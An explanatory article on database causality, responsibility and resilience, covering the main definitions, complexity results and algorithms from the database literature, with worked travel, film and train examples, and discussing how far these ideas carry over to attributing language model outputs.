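# What database causality and responsibility research offers for attributing model behaviour

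## Database queries, their causes, and the attribution of model outputs

Database causality is a branch of database theory that studies which stored records cause a query's result and how much each record matters to that result. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) gave the field its main definitions by adapting Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's general theory of causation. In machine learning, attribution is the similar problem of finding which training examples, internal parts of the model or documents in its input caused a trained model's output. Database research offers exact definitions and proofs of how hard the defined quantities are to compute. A model only partly resembles a query, however, and how much of this work helps with a model depends on how close the resemblance is.

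### Tables, queries and provenance

A relational database stores data in tables, and each row is a record. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009), a survey of methods for tracking where query results come from, uses the database of an imaginary travel portal as an example. One table lists agencies and the other lists the tours they sell. The example can be followed without three of the eight records, which are tours by cable car, bus and train.

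| Record | Table | Content |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Agencies | BayTours, phone 415-1200 |
| t2 | Agencies | HarborCruz, phone 831-3000 |
| t5 | Tours | Boat to Santa Cruz, BayTours, 250 dollars |
| t6 | Tours | Boat to Monterey, BayTours, 400 dollars |
| t7 | Tours | Boat to Monterey, HarborCruz, 200 dollars |

A query is a rule for computing a new table from the stored ones. Suppose a user wants the name and phone number of every agency that sells a boat tour. The database system pairs each agency with the tours listed under its name, keeps the pairs with a boat tour, and returns the agency's name and phone number. The result has two rows, one for BayTours and one for HarborCruz.

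This is a conjunctive query. Bertossi (2023), in *From Database Repairs to Causality in Databases and Beyond*, writes such a query as a formula ∃y (P1(x1) ∧ … ∧ Pm(xm)), where each P stands for a table and the formula holds when matching records exist in all the tables. In the travel example, a name n and a phone number p form an answer if Agencies contains a record with n and p, and Tours contains a boat tour with the same n. Because the formula has no "not", adding a record can create an answer but never remove one. Queries with this property are called monotone, and much of what follows depends on it.

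For BayTours to be in the result, the database must contain its agency record, t1, and at least one of its boat tours. Cheney and colleagues call a set of records a witness if the query, run on that set alone, still returns the answer. The whole database is therefore a witness, and the number of witnesses can grow exponentially with the size of the database. Why-provenance, introduced in 2001, is a much smaller collection that contains only the witnesses the query itself assembles, with one record for each table it mentions. For BayTours these are {t1, t5} and {t1, t6}. Both are also minimal supports, meaning that the query would no longer return the answer if any record were removed from the set.

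Why-provenance and minimal supports can differ because why-provenance depends on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues show this with a table that contains the records (1, 2) and (1, 3). One query returns every record (x, y). Another returns every record (x, y) for which some record (x, z) exists, a condition that (x, y) always meets by itself. The two queries return the same rows on every database, but the longer one adds a witness containing both records to the why-provenance of (1, 2). The minimal support is {(1, 2)} for both queries. Cheney and colleagues prove that minimal supports are the same for all equivalent queries of this class, so a definition of cause based on minimal supports depends on what the query computes rather than how it is written.

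Lineage puts the same information into a logical formula. Give each record a variable that is true when the record is present, join the records of each match with "and", and join the matches with "or". The lineage of the BayTours answer is

(t1 ∧ t5) ∨ (t1 ∧ t6).

The word also has an older sense, the set of all records that contributed, which here is {t1, t5, t6}. This set does not show that t5 and t6 need not occur together.

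Engineers can obtain provenance eagerly or lazily. In the eager approach, they alter the query so that it carries annotations as it runs. This takes extra time and storage, but the provenance remains available if the source data are later lost. In the lazy approach, they leave the query unchanged and use the source data, the result and the query to reconstruct the provenance when they need it. Both approaches require the query in a form that allows reasoning about provenance.

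Where-provenance identifies where the values in a result were copied from. The name and number in the BayTours row both come from t1. Nothing in the row comes from t5 or t6, but the row would not exist without them. A result can therefore depend on records that it copies nothing from. This distinction also matters when the result is a paragraph of text and the candidate sources are documents.

### From lineage to causes

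Meliou and colleagues motivate their definitions with a query on the film database IMDb. A user who knows Tim Burton's dark, gothic films asks for the genres of everything Burton has directed. The results include Fantasy and Horror, as expected, but also Music and Musical. The lineage of those two unexpected answers contains 137 records in total. It is correct and complete but useless as an explanation, because it doesn't rank the records or give the user any idea where to look.

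The lineage of Musical alone is small enough to take apart. Meliou and colleagues put it at ten records, though their ranking lists nine, three directors and six films. The query matched on the last name only, and the database has three directors called Burton. Tim Burton made "Sweeney Todd". David Burton made "The Melody Lingers On" and "Let's Fall in Love" in the 1930s, and Humphrey Burton made "Candide", "Flight" and "Manon Lescaut". In terms of directors and films, the lineage is

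The query returns this answer if the database contains both Tim and *Sweeney Todd*; David and at least one of *Melody* and *Let's Fall in Love*; or Humphrey and at least one of *Candide*, *Flight* and *Manon Lescaut*.

Before looking for causes in this formula, the analyst has to decide which records can count as causes. These records are called endogenous, and the analyst may remove them, while exogenous records stay fixed. Roy's *Causality in Databases*, a set of university course slides, describes exogenous records as those the user considers verified or trusted, and endogenous records as untrusted or of interest. In the film example, the directors and films are endogenous, and the tables that link directors to films and films to genres are exogenous. Users can choose which records are endogenous, even when they pose the question. Someone who suspects errors in the list of directors can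 make only that table endogenous.

The definitions then go as follows. Let D be the database and t an endogenous record.

- The record t is a *counterfactual cause* of an answer if D yields the answer and D without t does not.
- It is an *actual cause* if there is a set Γ of other endogenous records such that D without Γ still yields the answer, and D without both Γ and t does not. The set Γ is a *contingency set* for t.
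- Its *responsibility* is ρ(t) = 1 / (1 + min |Γ|), where the minimum runs over all contingency sets for t. A record that is not a cause has responsibility 0.

In the travel example, t1 is a counterfactual cause of the BayTours answer, so its smallest contingency set is empty and its responsibility is 1. Deleting t5 alone does not remove the answer, because t6 still supports it. Once t6 is deleted, deleting t5 does remove the answer, so t5 is an actual cause with responsibility 1/2. By symmetry, so is t6.

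The same procedure ranks the Burton records. For "Sweeney Todd" to become decisive, all five matches through David and Humphrey must fail while Tim's record stays in place. Deleting David's and Humphrey's records achieves this. No single deletion could, because the two men's matches share no record. The smallest contingency set therefore has two members, so the score is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3.

"Manon Lescaut" needs a larger contingency set. Humphrey's record has to stay, because the film supports nothing without it, so his other two films, "Flight" and "Candide", must be removed individually. David's and Tim's records must also be removed. The contingency set therefore has four members, {David, "Flight", "Candide", Tim}, which gives "Manon Lescaut" a score of 1/5. Each of the three directors scores 1/3, and each of David's two films scores 1/4.

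Meliou and colleagues are pleased with this ranking, with some reason. "Sweeney Todd" is the one musical that Tim Burton directed, which is a surprising fact about the data. The three directors with equal scores show that the query was ambiguous. "Manon Lescaut" ranks at the bottom, below Humphrey Burton's record, which explains its presence. But the formula does not measure how interesting a record is. Tim Burton's own record, which would surprise nobody, has the same score of 1/3 as those of the other two Burtons. Responsibility is based on how many other records must be removed before the answer depends on this one, and it does not account for what the user already knew.

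The scores also depend heavily on which records are treated as endogenous. If only the films are endogenous, directors can no longer be deleted, and each film becomes decisive only after the other five have been deleted. All six films then score 1/6, so "Sweeney Todd" ties with "Manon Lescaut". Making a record exogenous can also stop another record from being a cause. If the travel portal trusts t6 and treats it as exogenous, the lineage of the BayTours answer becomes (t1 ∧ t5) ∨ t1, which is equivalent to t1. No contingency set can now make t5 decisive, so its responsibility drops from 1/2 to 0, although t5 itself has not changed.

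Contingency sets are needed because the simple counterfactual test fails when causes are redundant, a situation called overdetermination. *WHY SO? or WHY NO?*, a companion paper by Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, repeats a standard example from Halpern and Pearl. Alice and Bob each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would break it. The bottle would still break without Alice's throw, and likewise without Bob's, so the counterfactual test counts neither throw as a cause. With contingency sets, both throws are actual causes, because each one determines whether the bottle breaks once the other is removed.

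In a variant of the story, Alice's rock gets there first, and Bob's would have hit the bottle only if hers had missed. This is preemption, and most people would name Alice alone as the cause. As formulas, the two stories are A ∨ B and A ∨ (¬A ∧ B), which have identical truth tables, so cancelling throws and checking the bottle cannot distinguish them. Halpern and Pearl's theory can distinguish them because it uses a causal network that includes the intermediate events. The companion paper proposes a definition that takes the form of the formula into account, and under it Bob's throw is not a cause. The definition for conjunctive queries omits the causal network, which loses little because one match of a query does not preempt another. The omission matters more for a neural network in which one part takes over when another fails.

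Responsibility is also a coarse measure of how much each record contributes to an answer. In one of Bertossi's examples, an answer has two minimal supports, one with three records and one with two, and they share one record. The shared record scores 1, and every other record scores 1/2, whether it belongs to the larger support or the smaller. Dissatisfied with results like this, database researchers have turned to other scores, including the Shapley value.

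### Questions about missing answers

All of this concerns why-so questions, which are about why a query returned a particular answer. Users also have why-no questions, such as why a favourite student is missing from the Dean's list. Meliou and colleagues handle these by treating the real database as exogenous background and the records that could have been in it but are not as endogenous. A missing record is a counterfactual cause of the non-answer if adding it would produce the answer, and an actual cause if adding it would do so once some other missing records are in place. The responsibility formula stays the same, with additions in place of deletions.

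Suppose an agency called CoastLine is missing from the travel portal's list of boat operators because the portal's tables contain neither an agency record nor a boat tour for it. Adding either record would put CoastLine on the list only if the other had already been added, so each missing record has responsibility 1/2. If CoastLine already had its agency record, the missing tour would have responsibility 1.

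The definition takes the list of candidate missing records as given, and Meliou and colleagues leave its construction to other work. A database's columns and their possible values at least limit what could go on that list. With a language model, a why-no question might be why the model failed to mention a medicine's side effect. The candidates would then include every sentence on the subject that someone could have written and put in the training data.

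### How a language model produces an output

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Training typically starts from random parameters. The training program takes a batch of text, computes a loss that is high wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually followed, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this over a huge collection of documents. Developers usually then train the model further, on sample conversations or with rewards for good answers, to make it an assistant.

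The parameters usually stay fixed after training. To respond to a prompt, the computer runs the prompt's tokens through the function, a step called a forward pass, to get probabilities for the next token. It chooses a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The function consists of layers. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons, which process each position separately. The numbers these parts compute during a forward pass are their activations. Researchers can choose single neurons, whole heads or whole layers as the components.

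*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the main kinds of attribution in one notation. A model trained on data points x(1), …, x(n) has components c1, …, cm and gives an output f(x) for a new input x. Training data attribution assigns each training point a score ψj(x) for its influence on that output. Component attribution assigns each component a score γk(x). Feature attribution scores the parts of the input. Many systems fetch documents with a search engine and place them before the user's question, and feature attribution covers these documents too, since each counts as one part of the input.

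Database causality is defined for outcomes that are either present or absent, so an influence score alone does not identify a cause. Let p(S) be the probability that a model trained on the set S gives to a particular output. The outcome counts as present when p(S) ≥ τ, for a threshold τ chosen by the analyst. The database definitions then apply without change. A training example is a counterfactual cause if the outcome is present when the model is trained on the full set and absent when only that example is removed. It is an actual cause if, after some contingency set of other examples is removed, the outcome is present with the example and absent without it.

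| Database | Training data | Components | Documents in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Training example | Neuron, attention head or layer | Document |
| Query | Training run, then a forward pass | Forward pass | Forward pass |
| Deletion of a record | Retraining without the example | Ablation | Forward pass without the document |
| Answer present or absent | Output probability above or below a threshold | The same | The same |
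| Exogenous records | Trusted data, training settings, the prompt | Components left alone, the prompt | The question, the model itself |
| Contingency set | Other examples left out | Other components ablated | Other documents withdrawn |
| Lineage | None | None | None |

### Where the correspondence is loose

Attributing a model output requires a threshold, which an answer to a conjunctive query does not, and changing the threshold can change a training example's responsibility even when the model and data stay the same. Suppose an output has probability 0.62, and leaving out either of two training examples lowers the probability by 0.07, while leaving out both lowers it by 0.14. At a threshold of 0.6, each example is a counterfactual cause with responsibility 1. At a threshold of 0.5, neither is decisive alone, but each becomes decisive once the other is removed, so each has responsibility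 1/2.

Training is also random. The starting parameters are random, and the order of the examples usually is too, so two runs on identical data end with different parameters and somewhat different outputs. The outcome therefore depends on both S and the random choices r. An analyst can hold r fixed, but then a finding about causes applies only to that run. Alternatively, the analyst can average p(S, r) over many runs and apply the threshold to the average, which supports a claim about the training procedure in general but requires many more runs. Meliou and colleagues did not face this choice because a database returns the same answer every time.

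"Deletion" is ambiguous too, at least for model components. Deleting a record removes it from the table, but a neuron in the middle of a network still has to pass a value to the next layer. An ablation therefore sets the neuron's activation to zero, to its average, or to the value it had on some other input, and these choices can give different results.

Monotonicity, the property that adding a record never removes an answer, also fails, even for simple database queries that compute averages. Cheney and colleagues consider a query for the average boat fare at each destination, restricted to averages above 250 dollars. Its one answer is 300 dollars for Monterey, which the query computes from t6 and t7 and which is not stored in the data. Deleting t7 raises the average to 400. Deleting t6 lowers it to 200, which removes Monterey from the result. Adding a 100-dollar boat trip to Monterey also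 removes it, by lowering the average to about 233. A trained model is closer to this query than to the one listing boat operators, because all its training examples affect the same parameters, and some have opposing effects. This affects why-no questions in particular. Under a monotone query, an answer can be missing only because some record is missing, but a model may fail to give an answer because of something its training data did contain, such as conversations in which the assistant declines to answer.

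Conjunctive queries also guarantee small minimal supports. The boat query mentions two tables, so a minimal support for any of its answers has at most two records, even if the database has billions. There is no comparable limit on the number of training examples needed to produce a sentence. A model might depend on one document for an obscure telephone number and on millions for its grammar, and no query text exists that we could check to see which case applies.

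A model also has no record of lineage. Each training step adjusts the same parameters as every earlier step without recording which example caused which change, so ordinary training has no equivalent of the eager approach. A developer could log every batch and update, but the log would show the order of events, not which sets of examples suffice for a given output. The lazy approach needs a query whose structure allows working backwards from the result, and a model's billions of parameters lack that structure. A researcher can save every activation during a forward pass, but this does not provide a formula over components either.

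Without a formula, the direct way to find a contingency set is to remove subsets of the data and check whether the result changes. The nine Burton records have 512 subsets, and a computer can run the film query on all of them in moments. Doing the same with nine training examples would require 512 training runs.

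## Theorems on finding causes and smallest contingency sets in databases

The number of subsets doubles with each added candidate, so n candidates have 2ⁿ. Complexity theory studies whether an algorithm could avoid testing them all. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size. A computer can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, but nobody knows how to find one in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for all of them. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as an NP-complete one.

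### Causes in arbitrary causal models

Halpern and Pearl's general theory describes a situation with variables, and an equation gives the value of each endogenous variable in terms of the others. To test whether one variable caused an outcome, the analyst sets some of the other variables to hypothetical values and checks whether changing the first variable then changes the outcome. Deleting records from a database is a special case in which each variable has the value "present" or "absent".

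Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved in 2002 that deciding whether something is a cause is NP-complete when every variable has two possible values. With more values, the problem is complete for a class called Σ₂, which most theorists believe is harder than NP. Solving a Σ₂ problem requires finding a choice that passes a test covering exponentially many cases.

These results apply to the definition that Halpern and Pearl published in 2001. They revised it in 2005, partly because of an example in which A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots and kills a prisoner. The prisoner dies if (A ∧ B) ∨ C. The 2001 definition counts A's loading of the gun as a cause, because it would have been decisive if B had shot and C had not. The revised definition also requires the outcome to still occur when the analyst makes only some of these hypothetical changes. If only C's action changes, nobody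 shoots and the prisoner lives, so A is no longer a cause.

The extra requirement makes causes harder to find. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, proved that under the revised definition, deciding whether a single variable is a cause is Σ₂-complete, even when every variable has only two values. If a cause may consist of several variables acting together, the problem also includes checking that no smaller set of those variables is a cause, and it falls in a complexity class that they defined for this purpose.

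Computing responsibility is only a little harder than deciding whether something is a cause. An algorithm can find the responsibility score by binary search, using about log n tests of whether the score exceeds a given value, though each test is a hard problem.

### Finding every cause with one query

Conjunctive queries avoid this difficulty because their lineage contains no "not". Meliou and colleagues take the lineage of an answer and set the variable of every exogenous record to true. They then delete every redundant conjunct, meaning one that contains all the variables of another conjunct and at least one more. They prove that an endogenous record is an actual cause exactly when its variable appears in a remaining conjunct.

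Consider the query R(x, y), S(y), which is true if the second value of some record in R occurs in S. The database contains R(4, 3), R(3, 3) and S(3), and R(4, 3) is exogenous. The lineage is

(R(4, 3) ∧ S(3)) ∨ (R(3, 3) ∧ S(3)).

Setting R(4, 3) to true leaves S(3) ∨ (R(3, 3) ∧ S(3)). The longer conjunct is redundant, so S(3) is the only cause. If R(4, 3) were endogenous, neither conjunct would be redundant and all three records would be causes.

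To see why the theorem holds, suppose a record t occurs in a non-redundant conjunct. If every endogenous record outside that conjunct is deleted, no other match survives, because it would have to be a smaller conjunct inside this one, which would make this one redundant. Deleting t then removes the answer. If instead every conjunct containing t is redundant, each contains a smaller conjunct without t. Whenever a match with t survives some deletions, the smaller one survives too, so deleting t never removes the answer.

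The proof supplies a contingency set directly, so no search is needed. The list of matches is also short enough to write out, because a query that mentions m tables has at most nᵐ matches in a database of n records. Here m stays fixed as the database grows, since data complexity measures difficulty for a fixed query.

Meliou and colleagues also show that a database system can find all the causes by running one query, which can be written in SQL. In the example above, if every record of S is endogenous, the part of the query that finds causes in R returns each endogenous R(x, y) that matches a record S(y), unless an exogenous record of R matches the same S(y). In general, the query needs the negation expressed by "unless". Removing R(4, 3) from the database makes R(3, 3) a cause, whereas removing records never adds results to a query without negation.

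Negation is unnecessary if each table is wholly endogenous or wholly exogenous and the query mentions each endogenous table only once. Every conjunct then has exactly one record from each endogenous table, so no conjunct can contain another, and every endogenous record in a match is a cause.

### Smallest contingency sets as minimum cuts

The contingency set in the proof above, which is everything outside one match, is usually far too large to give a record's responsibility. For some queries an algorithm for network flow finds the smallest one. Meliou and colleagues illustrate it with the query R(x, y), S(y, z). Let R be a table of trains to ports and S a table of ferries, so that the query is true if any train connects with any ferry. Suppose trains run from Bath, Bristol and Oxford to Poole and from York to Hull, and ferries run from Poole to Cherbourg and from Hull to Rotterdam and Zeebrugge.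 All records are endogenous. To compute the responsibility of the Bath–Poole train:

1. Draw a point for each station, port and destination, and a line for each train and ferry. Add a source joined to every station and a target joined to every destination.
2. Each route from source to target now uses one train and one ferry that meet at a port, so it corresponds to one match. A cut is a set of lines whose removal blocks every route. Deleting the corresponding records makes the query false.
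3. Give each train and ferry a removal cost of 1, except the Bath–Poole train, which costs 0. Give the added lines at the source and target an infinite cost, since they are not records.
4. Choose a route that uses the Bath–Poole train and give the rest of it, here the Poole–Cherbourg ferry, an infinite cost. The cut then cannot include that ferry, and the Bath train keeps its connection.
5. Find the cheapest cut. It consists of the Bath–Poole train, at no cost, and the trains from Bristol, Oxford and York, at a cost of 3.
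6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other route through the record and take the lowest cost. Here there is only one route, so the responsibility is 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4.

Without step 4, the minimum cut would include the Poole–Cherbourg ferry and the York–Hull train, with a total weight of 2. The Bath train would then connect with nothing, so deleting it would make no difference.

| Record | Smallest contingency set | Responsibility |
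|---|---|---|
| York–Hull train | Poole–Cherbourg | 1/2 |
| Poole–Cherbourg ferry | York–Hull | 1/2 |
| Hull–Rotterdam ferry | Hull–Zeebrugge, Poole–Cherbourg | 1/3 |
| Hull–Zeebrugge ferry | Hull–Rotterdam, Poole–Cherbourg | 1/3 |
| Bath–Poole train | Bristol–Poole, Oxford–Poole, York–Hull | 1/4 |

The trains from Bristol and Oxford also score 1/4. The Ford–Fulkerson algorithm finds a minimum cut in polynomial time, and the number of routes is polynomial too.

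The same construction works for any linear query, meaning one whose tables can be ordered so that each variable occurs only in consecutive tables. In that order, the tables form successive layers of the network. The triangle query, R(x, y), S(y, z), T(z, x), has no such order. In the order R, S, T, the variable x occurs in R and T but not in S, and every other order also separates two tables that share a variable.

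Computing responsibility for the triangle query is NP-hard. One proof turns a logical formula with n variables and m clauses, each joining three terms with "or", into a database. For each variable, it builds a ring of 12m overlapping matches. Exactly two smallest sets of deletions break every match in a ring. Each contains 6m deletions, and one stands for "true" and the other for "false". For each clause, the proof adds one more match, which uses a record from each of three rings. The deletions in the rings also break this match exactly when the chosen truth values satisfy the clause. A set of 6mn deletions that breaks every match therefore exists if and only if some choice of truth values satisfies the whole formula, which is NP-complete to decide.

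Meliou and colleagues presented these two examples as instances of a dichotomy. They claimed that for every conjunctive query without self-joins (one that mentions no table twice), responsibility is either computable in polynomial time or NP-hard, and they gave a rule for telling which. They also proved that the kind of relational query that finds causes cannot compute responsibility even in some of the polynomial-time cases, so a database system needs a separate algorithm for the scores.

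### The error in the dichotomy

The dichotomy exists, but the 2010 rule misclassified some queries. Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues, including two of the original authors, found the mistake while trying to extend the result to databases with functional dependencies, which are rules such as "each employee has one department". They report it in *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (2015).

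The mistake concerned a shortcut called domination. In the query A(x), R(x, y), S(y, z), T(z, x), which is the triangle query with an extra table A, each record R(a, b) can match only together with A(a). Deleting A(a) therefore breaks every match that deleting R(a, b) would break, and perhaps more. It seemed to follow that a smallest contingency set never needs records from R or, for the same reason, from T. Treating R and T as exogenous makes the query easy.

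But removing a contingency set for a record must leave at least one of that record's matches intact. Suppose the record is S(b, c) and its only match uses A(a). The contingency set may have to include other records of R that begin with a, and A(a) cannot replace them, because removing it would destroy the only match for S(b, c). Freire and colleagues proved that responsibility for this query is in fact NP-complete for records in R, S and T, though not for records in A.

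The shortcut is valid for a simpler quantity, which they named resilience: the smallest number of endogenous records whose deletion makes the query false. No match has to remain after the deletions, so replacing R(a, b) with A(a) is always safe, and the resilience of this query can be computed in polynomial time. The two problems therefore differ in difficulty for this query. Resilience is never the harder one, because an algorithm for responsibility can also compute it. The method is to add a new match that shares no values with the existing data and compute the responsibility of one of its records. That record becomes decisive only once every old match is gone, so the size of its smallest contingency set equals the resilience of the original database.

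The corrected rule depends on whether a query contains a triad, which is a set of three endogenous tables in which each pair is connected, through shared variables, by a path that avoids every variable of the third table. In the triangle query, for example, R and S share y, which is not in T, and the other two pairs are connected in the same way. Resilience is NP-complete if a triad remains after all dominated tables are made exogenous, and polynomial otherwise. The same rule holds for responsibility, except that a stricter condition called full domination replaces domination. A table is fully dominated if every variable that links it to other endogenous parts of the query also occurs in a smaller table whose variables all belong to the first table.

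| Query | Resilience | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| R(x, y), S(y, z) | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| R(x, y), S(y, z), T(z, x) | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| A(x), R(x, y), S(y, z), T(z, x) | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| A(x), B(y), R(x, y), S(y, z), T(z, x) | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| A(x), B(y), C(z), W(x, y, z) | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Adding the table B to the third query makes responsibility easy to compute again, because A and B together cover both variables of R. A longer query is therefore not always harder. Functional dependencies can also help. If each value of x determines the value of y, the resilience of the last query in the table can be computed in polynomial time.

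A user who wants only the strongest causes can compute resilience and skip the other scores. Freire and colleagues prove that every record in a smallest set whose deletion makes the query false has the highest responsibility of any record. In the travel example, the smallest such set contains the York–Hull train and the Poole–Cherbourg ferry, the two records that score 1/2. To find any other records with the same responsibility, the user can delete each candidate in turn and check whether the resilience falls by one.

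### Repairs, vertex covers and approximate answers

Other researchers had already studied the same computation under different names. *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (Bertossi, 2023) relates causes to database repairs. A database may come with a constraint forbidding certain combinations of records. A repair is a part of the database that obeys the constraint but would break it if any deleted record were restored. The query "does any train connect with a ferry?" can be turned into the constraint "no train connects with a ferry". A record t is then an actual cause with a contingency set Γ that contains no unnecessary records exactly when deleting Γ and t together leaves a repair. Deleting all four trains leaves one such repair, which shows that the Bath–Poole train is a cause with a contingency set of three. The repairs with the fewest deletions give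 the causes with the highest responsibility.

The equivalent problem in graph theory is vertex cover. Each record is a point, and a loop is drawn around the records in each minimal support. A cover is a set of points that touches every loop, and the resilience is the size of the smallest cover. Bertossi describes responsibility as the size of the smallest cover that contains a given record, but the cover must also miss at least one loop when that record is removed. The Bath–Poole train, the Poole–Cherbourg ferry and the York–Hull train touch every loop, but so do the last two alone. Counting that cover would give the Bath train a score of 1/3, when its responsibility is 1/4.

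Bertossi uses these links to derive hardness results for the worst-case conjunctive queries, for which computing responsibility is as hard as in arbitrary two-valued causal models under the 2001 definition. Finding causes is therefore easier in databases for every conjunctive query, but computing responsibility is easier only for queries of certain forms.

Even for a hard query, strong causes can be confirmed quickly because their contingency sets are small. To check whether a record has a contingency set of at most k records, an algorithm can protect one match that contains the record. It then takes any match that does not contain the record, tries deleting each of its unprotected records in turn, and repeats this step with the matches that remain. Each match has at most m records, so k deletions lead to at most mᵏ branches. For a query with three tables, that is 243 branches when k is 5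 and about 3.5 billion when k is 20. Problems whose running time grows explosively only with a parameter like k are called fixed-parameter tractable, and Bertossi traces this result to the limit that the query places on the size of each match.

*A Unified Approach for Resilience and Causal Responsibility with Integer Linear Programming* (Makhija and Gatterbauer, 2022) replaces the separate algorithms with one. Each record gets a variable that is 1 if the record is deleted and 0 if it is kept. The variables in each match must sum to at least 1, and a standard solver minimises the total. Solving such a program is NP-complete in general, but it takes polynomial time if the variables may be fractions. Makhija and Gatterbauer prove that allowing fractions does not change the optimum for any query without self-joins whose resilience is easy. A solver therefore handles the easy queries quickly,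 even if nobody has identified them as easy.

Responsibility needs more care because one of the record's own matches has to survive. With one train and three ferries from the same port, making one ferry decisive takes two deletions. A fully fractional program instead deletes half of the train and half of each of the other two ferries, for a total of 1.5. Makhija and Gatterbauer prevent this by restricting the variables for whether the record's own matches survive to 0 or 1. The program can still be solved in polynomial time, because the solver can try each of those matches in turn as the survivor.

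The fractional solution also gives an approximation for hard queries. If a match has at most m records and their variables sum to at least 1, at least one variable is 1/m or more. Deleting every record whose variable is that large breaks every match and uses at most m times the minimum number of deletions.

The results so far assume that a table holds each record once, but real databases allow copies, and deleting a record then means deleting all its copies. Domination then fails, because A(a) may have a hundred copies and R(a, b) only one. Makhija and Gatterbauer show that, when copies are allowed, resilience and responsibility are both NP-complete for every query with three tables connected as in a triad, whether or not another table dominates one of them.

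### Missing answers and self-joins

Explaining a missing answer is easy for every conjunctive query. In a why-no question, the contingency set consists of records to add. An answer needs only one match, which has at most m records, so a smallest contingency set has at most m − 1. For a query with three tables and 1,000 candidate records, an algorithm has to test fewer than half a million sets for each record. Contingency sets for why-so questions have no such limit. For example, every new train to Poole adds a record to the smallest contingency set of the Bath–Poole train.

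Self-joins make why-so questions harder. In *New Results for the Complexity of Resilience for Binary Conjunctive Queries*, Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2019) proved that resilience is NP-complete for R(x, y), R(y, z), which differs from the easy train-and-ferry query only by using one table twice. Responsibility for this query, which the 2010 paper had left open, is also hard, because adding an unrelated match reduces resilience to responsibility here too. If R lists flights and the query is true when any two connect, one flight can be the first leg of some journeys and the second leg of others. It would need a line in both layers of the network, and a minimum cut would treat the two lines as separate deletions.

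Another of their hard queries, R(x), S(x, y), R(y), is equivalent to the vertex cover problem. If R lists the vertices of a graph and S its edges, the query is true when some edge has both ends in R. You can make it false with the fewest deletions by removing from R a smallest set of vertices that touches every edge.

No full classification of queries with self-joins exists yet. Freire and colleagues classified the queries that use one table exactly twice and have at most two columns in every table. Among the queries that use one table three times, they left seven open. Makhija and Gatterbauer settled five of these with a program that searches for small databases that behave like an edge in the vertex cover problem. Such a database has a designated set of records at each end, and deleting either set, or both, lowers its resilience by exactly one. Joining copies end to end must not create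 extra matches. If such a database exists for a query, the query's resilience is NP-complete. The program found one for each of the five queries within two hours, which showed that all five are hard.

In the most recent advance, *The Complexity of Resilience for Digraph Queries*, Bodirsky and Semanišinová (2026) consider databases with a single two-column table, which can be seen as a graph of points and arrows, with duplicate arrows allowed. A query is a list of patterns and is true if the graph contains any of them. They prove that, for each such query, finding the fewest arrows whose removal eliminates every pattern is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. The same is conjectured, but not yet proven, for all conjunctive queries.

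### Three conditions behind the easy cases

The easy cases rely on three properties of conjunctive queries: the outcome is monotone, each minimal support has at most m records, and running the query produces the lineage.

| Result | Monotone outcome | Small minimal supports | Recorded lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes are the records in non-redundant conjuncts | Necessary | Keep the list of matches polynomial | Supplies the conjuncts |
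| Minimum cut gives responsibility for linear queries | Necessary | Keep the number of routes polynomial | Supplies the network |
| Search with mᵏ branches; approximation within a factor of m | Necessary | Set the value of m | Supplies the matches |
| Why-no responsibility is polynomial | Necessary | Limit contingency sets to m − 1 | Not used |
| The smallest set whose deletion removes the answer has top responsibility | Not used | Not used | Not used |

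Without monotonicity, minimal supports no longer identify the causes. Suppose that item a produces an outcome, b suppresses it, and c cancels b, which gives the formula a ∧ (¬b ∨ c). With all three items present, the outcome occurs, and removing c stops it, so c is a counterfactual cause with responsibility 1. But c is not in the only minimal support, {a}, because a is sufficient alone.

Even when the outcome is monotone, large minimal supports can be too numerous to list. If 101 people vote and a majority decides, any 51 votes in favour form a minimal support, so a unanimous vote has about 2 × 10²⁹ of them. Each voter's responsibility is still easy to compute, because the votes are interchangeable. The conditions are therefore sufficient for these algorithms, but a problem that doesn't meet them can be easy for other reasons.

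When the outcome is monotone, an analyst can also recover part of the missing lineage through tests. The analyst starts with all the items, removes them one at a time, and puts an item back whenever its removal stops the outcome. After n tests, the remaining items form a minimal support, which is only one of the supports that the lineage would list. *Towards a Dichotomy for Minimally Factorizing the Provenance* (Makhija, 2021) shows that even when the lineage is complete, rewriting it as the shortest equivalent formula is NP-complete for queries with a triad.

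The last result in the table holds without any of the three conditions, although Freire and colleagues state it for queries. Let k be the size of the smallest set whose removal stops an outcome. Removing any k − 1 of its members leaves the outcome in place, so the remaining member is a cause with responsibility at least 1/k. No item can have higher responsibility, because its contingency set plus the item would then be a smaller set whose removal stops the outcome. The argument applies to any outcome that is either present or absent, including one computed by a neural network, but it gives no method for finding the smallest set.

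## Theorems on dividing responsibility among several causes

Responsibility scores rank the causes of an answer but do not divide the answer among them. Other scores divide it into shares or count the ways in which a record contributes, and the choice of score can change which record ranks highest.

### Responsibility and blame

The responsibility formula comes from the general theory of causation. Chockler and Halpern introduced it in *Responsibility and Blame* (2018, first published in 2003) with the example of an election with eleven voters. If the winner takes all eleven votes, no single voter could have changed the result. Five others would have to switch sides before one more switch mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/(1 + 5) = 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six voters on the winning side could have changed it alone, so each has responsibility 1.

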